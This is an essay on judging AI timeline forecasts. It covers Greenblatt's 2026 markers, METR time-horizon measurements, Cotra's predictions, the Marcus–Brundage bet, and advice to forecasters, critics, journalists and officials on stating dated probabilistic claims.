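| September 2026 | Engineers work 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes a task of many months | Staff reported a factor of 12 by November, but tasks fell well short |
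| October or November 2026 | AI can usually rebuild software on the scale of a major compiler from scratch | Largely met by the spring |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | No public sign |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Still open |

The table lists tasks that engineers do inside an AI company, and Greenblatt estimated AI's horizon on them by halving METR's figure. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks in February, which gives about six hours on the table's tasks, slightly less than a working day. Two weeks of work is 80 hours, so the June marker would require 160 hours on METR's tasks. At four months per doubling, 12 hours in February becomes 24 in June. The February measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 66 hours would have grown only to 132 by June.

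How much AI has sped up engineers is harder to judge. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The speed markers may still have been met, based on another of Greenblatt's estimates. He had written that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. Lifland and colleagues later inferred the same 70% speedup from METR's assessment of Anthropic. If Greenblatt's estimate is right, Anthropic's engineers would already be about ten times as fast, which he had considered only 15% likely by the end of 2026. This inference is weak, because AI may have sped up progress in ways other than engineering, and more computing power for experiments may explain part of the speedup.

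The task markers suggest that Anthropic will miss its date, and they should count for more because Anthropic's definition requires AI that can work alone. Most of the methods Lifland's group used in November also put the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is less capable than powerful AI, in July 2027 or later. But Lorica points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic's forecast is unlikely to come true, but it is too early to call it wrong.

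Greenblatt's own forecast for 2026 was too slow. He had expected December to look like the March row of the table, but METR's 80% horizon reached three hours in April, about eight months ahead of the trend he used. In another Redwood Research post that spring, he raised his chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He identified his main error as underestimating AI on very large software tasks with easily checked results. He also listed evidence against earlier dates, such as AI's poor judgement, which was improving more slowly than its other skills.

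The year before, Greenblatt (2025) had reported a surprise in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he wrote that he had found some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Those arguments implied a horizon of perhaps eight hours by August, which AI had not reached.

### What advocates can do

Other forecasters may find the list of planned revisions the most useful part of Greenblatt's post. He wrote that if June 2026 matched the faster timeline, he would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15%. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his dates slightly later. Readers could then check whether he changed his mind for the reasons he had given. Nobody can plan for every surprise, but a forecaster who can't name any result that would change the date probably isn't basing it on evidence.

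Readers can check predictions for the coming year much sooner. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra chose an easier and a harder feat in each of five areas, such as mathematics and video games. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier feat by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her scores from mid-August. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably make a passable visual novel. It had not clearly organised a child's birthday party or made a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph request. Of the harder feats, it had arguably managed one, a publishable mathematics paper, and was nowhere near managing another, planning a wedding.

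If Cotra is well calibrated, about four of the easier feats and one of the harder ones should happen by the end of the year. By August, three of the easier feats and perhaps one of the harder ones had happened, which is close to that pace or slightly ahead of it, though she thought AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She warned that feats that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI. Even careful wording left room for dispute, because AI had proved new theorems but, according to several people, couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper.

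Publishing a range makes a correction easier to judge. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) withdrew a forecast ten months before its deadline. Her median for METR's 50% horizon at the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February, so she wrote that her forecast was much too conservative. Readers could see how much uncertainty she had originally allowed for. The experiments on sea level and public statistics suggest that giving a range reduces trust in a forecaster only slightly, if at all, although none of them used AI dates.

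Forecasters also need to give the inputs behind a conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording may have been accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. Critics can correct published inputs, as they did Cotra's, but the experiments on trust didn't test whether publishing them also persuades people who can't follow them.

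The same is true of disclosing interests, but readers at least learn where to look for bias. Cotra began her November essay on METR's assessment by explaining that she worked at METR but had no part in the project. Bot Mutiny reports that METR was unpaid but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. The head of an AI company has a much larger interest, which disclosure doesn't remove. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI companies praising their technology can sound like propagandists, and that he disliked leaders who talk like prophets. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) blamed quasi-religious language about AI's dangers for a backlash. Sceptics can see what to check from Greenblatt's list of jobs, but not from Amodei's more memorable phrase, "country of geniuses".

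In the snow experiments, revising a forecast reduced trust less than getting it wrong, which is a good reason to announce revisions openly. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the trends continue for "only a year or two longer". That means mid-2027 to mid-2028, a conditional forecast that falls mostly later than Anthropic's original date. Someone who reads only that sentence can't tell that the date has moved or why. An explicit revision would give the old date, the new one and the evidence for the change.

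### What critics can do

A good criticism identifies something the forecaster could change, as titotal did in attacking the curve in the "AI 2027" model and Greenblatt did in arguing that Anthropic's date required progress far above the trend. Critics should also give their own probabilities. When Marcus called Eric Schmidt's prediction about AI and mathematics "pure fantasy", he gave no number, so nobody can score how wrong he was.

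Marcus has done better than most sceptics at putting his disagreements in writing. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered Musk a bet against AGI by 2029. They named five tasks and agreed to count any three as AGI. In 2024 Marcus also offered to bet against Musk's forecast of smarter-than-human AI by the end of 2025, which turned out to be wrong. Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor had raised the offer to $10 million.

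Marcus's most detailed bet is with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on in December 2024, which range from following the plot of a new film to writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide, and each task may use about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

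These terms leave much less room for dispute than "AGI by 2027", but the odds are little guide to what Marcus believes. As a money bet, Brundage's side makes sense only for someone at least 91% sure that AI will succeed (20 ÷ 22). Anyone less confident, including many enthusiasts, would prefer Marcus's side. The two men warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, and both promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins. Marcus could make his beliefs clear by stating a probability.

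The threshold is also high, because four of the tasks are at the limit of what the most skilled people can do and AI has to manage at least two of them even if it succeeds at all the others. A Marcus win would not show that AI falls short of ordinary adults. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They also gave a 96% chance that AI would manage at least three of his five earlier tasks before 2030, enough for him to have lost the bet he offered Musk.

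A Physics Forums thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes Marcus around September 2026 as saying that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That now looks too harsh. AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is a reasonable candidate for a Nobel-quality discovery, though the judges might require one in science rather than mathematics. Perhaps nobody has tried some of the other tasks under the agreed conditions, which is why Marcus and Brundage asked the judges to decide what is technically feasible.

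Another common criticism compares AI with an earlier technology that disappointed people. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) wrote that the mood in AI felt like that of the self-driving industry in 2018. In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo, Google's self-driving company, would buy up to 62,000 minivans. The news excited Lee, who thought driverless cars were about to become a large business. When he made the comparison in January 2025, Waymo's fleet was still far smaller than 62,000.

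AI has not stalled since then as self-driving cars did. Forecasters mostly underestimated its test scores and revenue over the following two years. But the comparison may still apply to work where rare mistakes have serious consequences, because AI's time horizon is far shorter when a high success rate is required. A critic could make the comparison testable by naming rare mistakes as the shared obstacle and predicting how slowly AI will overcome it. Musk's many failed predictions about self-driving cars are a good reason to doubt his next one, but they aren't evidence against METR's measurements.

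### Two slogans, rewritten

Someone who says "AGI by 2027" could make a claim like this instead, with invented numbers:

> I give a 30% chance that by 31 December 2027 an AI system on sale to the public will do remote office work as well as experienced professionals. The test uses 50 real assignments from each of 20 randomly chosen occupations. The AI gets the same instructions as a professional and costs no more. It passes an occupation if judges who don't know who did the work rate its version at least as good as the professional's on half the assignments. It has to pass 18 of the 20 occupations. I assume governments don't halt development. If no system has passed five occupations by 1 July 2027, I will lower my estimate to 10%.

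An opponent can now give a different probability, propose a bet, or object that short assignments don't test whether AI can learn a job over several months. The forecaster's probabilities also have to be consistent. If a bad result in July would lower the estimate from 30% to 10%, and good and bad results are equally likely, a good result should raise it to 50%, because 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%. A forecaster who would stay at 30% after a good result and fall to 10% after a bad one should already be below 30%.

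"It is all hype" is harder to rewrite because it could be about AI's abilities, its usefulness or the money behind it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a site that links news to dated predictions about AI, lists possible evidence for the last two. It includes a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, and a study which found that coding agents produced more code without more finished software, because people still had to review it. A critic who finds the study convincing could write:

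> Human review will keep coding agents from adding much finished software. I give a 75% chance that a study in 2027, with a design my opponent and I agree on beforehand, will find that companies using coding agents release less than 10% more working software per engineer than similar companies without them. If the gain is 25% or more, I will accept I was wrong about this bottleneck and raise my probability of an Automated Coder by the end of 2030 from 15% to 35%.

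This version doesn't require the critic to deny AI's results in mathematics. Critics could also test a broader claim, that AI will have no dramatic effect on the economy. A list that zeshen posted on the forum LessWrong includes conditions such as a college wage premium of at least 30% and an income share below 35% for the richest 1%. Anyone can check these against official figures, but AI could transform many jobs while every condition on the list still held. A sceptic who won on those terms would have shown only that there was no economic upheaval.

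### How to report a date

A journalist who reports a date should name the forecaster and the milestone, and give the probability and any conditions. If the forecaster has changed the date, the journalist should compare old and new figures of the same kind. In January 2026, reporters instead compared the most likely year in "AI 2027" with later medians.

Small omissions matter too. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A fuller sentence would be: "METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times." With only a few more words, this version shows readers that the estimate is uncertain and doesn't cover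 all of AI.

Officials should ask for the probability that AGI will arrive by the date that matters to their decision. Suppose one forecaster's median is four years away and another's is ten, both with the spread used in the first section (σ = 0.8). They would put the chance of AGI within ten years at 87% and 50%, and either is high enough for an official with a ten-year plan to prepare for. Their chances for the next three years would be 36% and 7%, so an official with a three-year plan has to look into why they disagree.

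For some decisions, a written threshold is more useful than a date. Anthropic's safety policy has one for research that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Cotra explains that meeting it requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company already had. Outsiders could challenge Anthropic because it had put the threshold in writing. But the policy also applies if Anthropic only expects such progress, and outsiders can't easily check that expectation.
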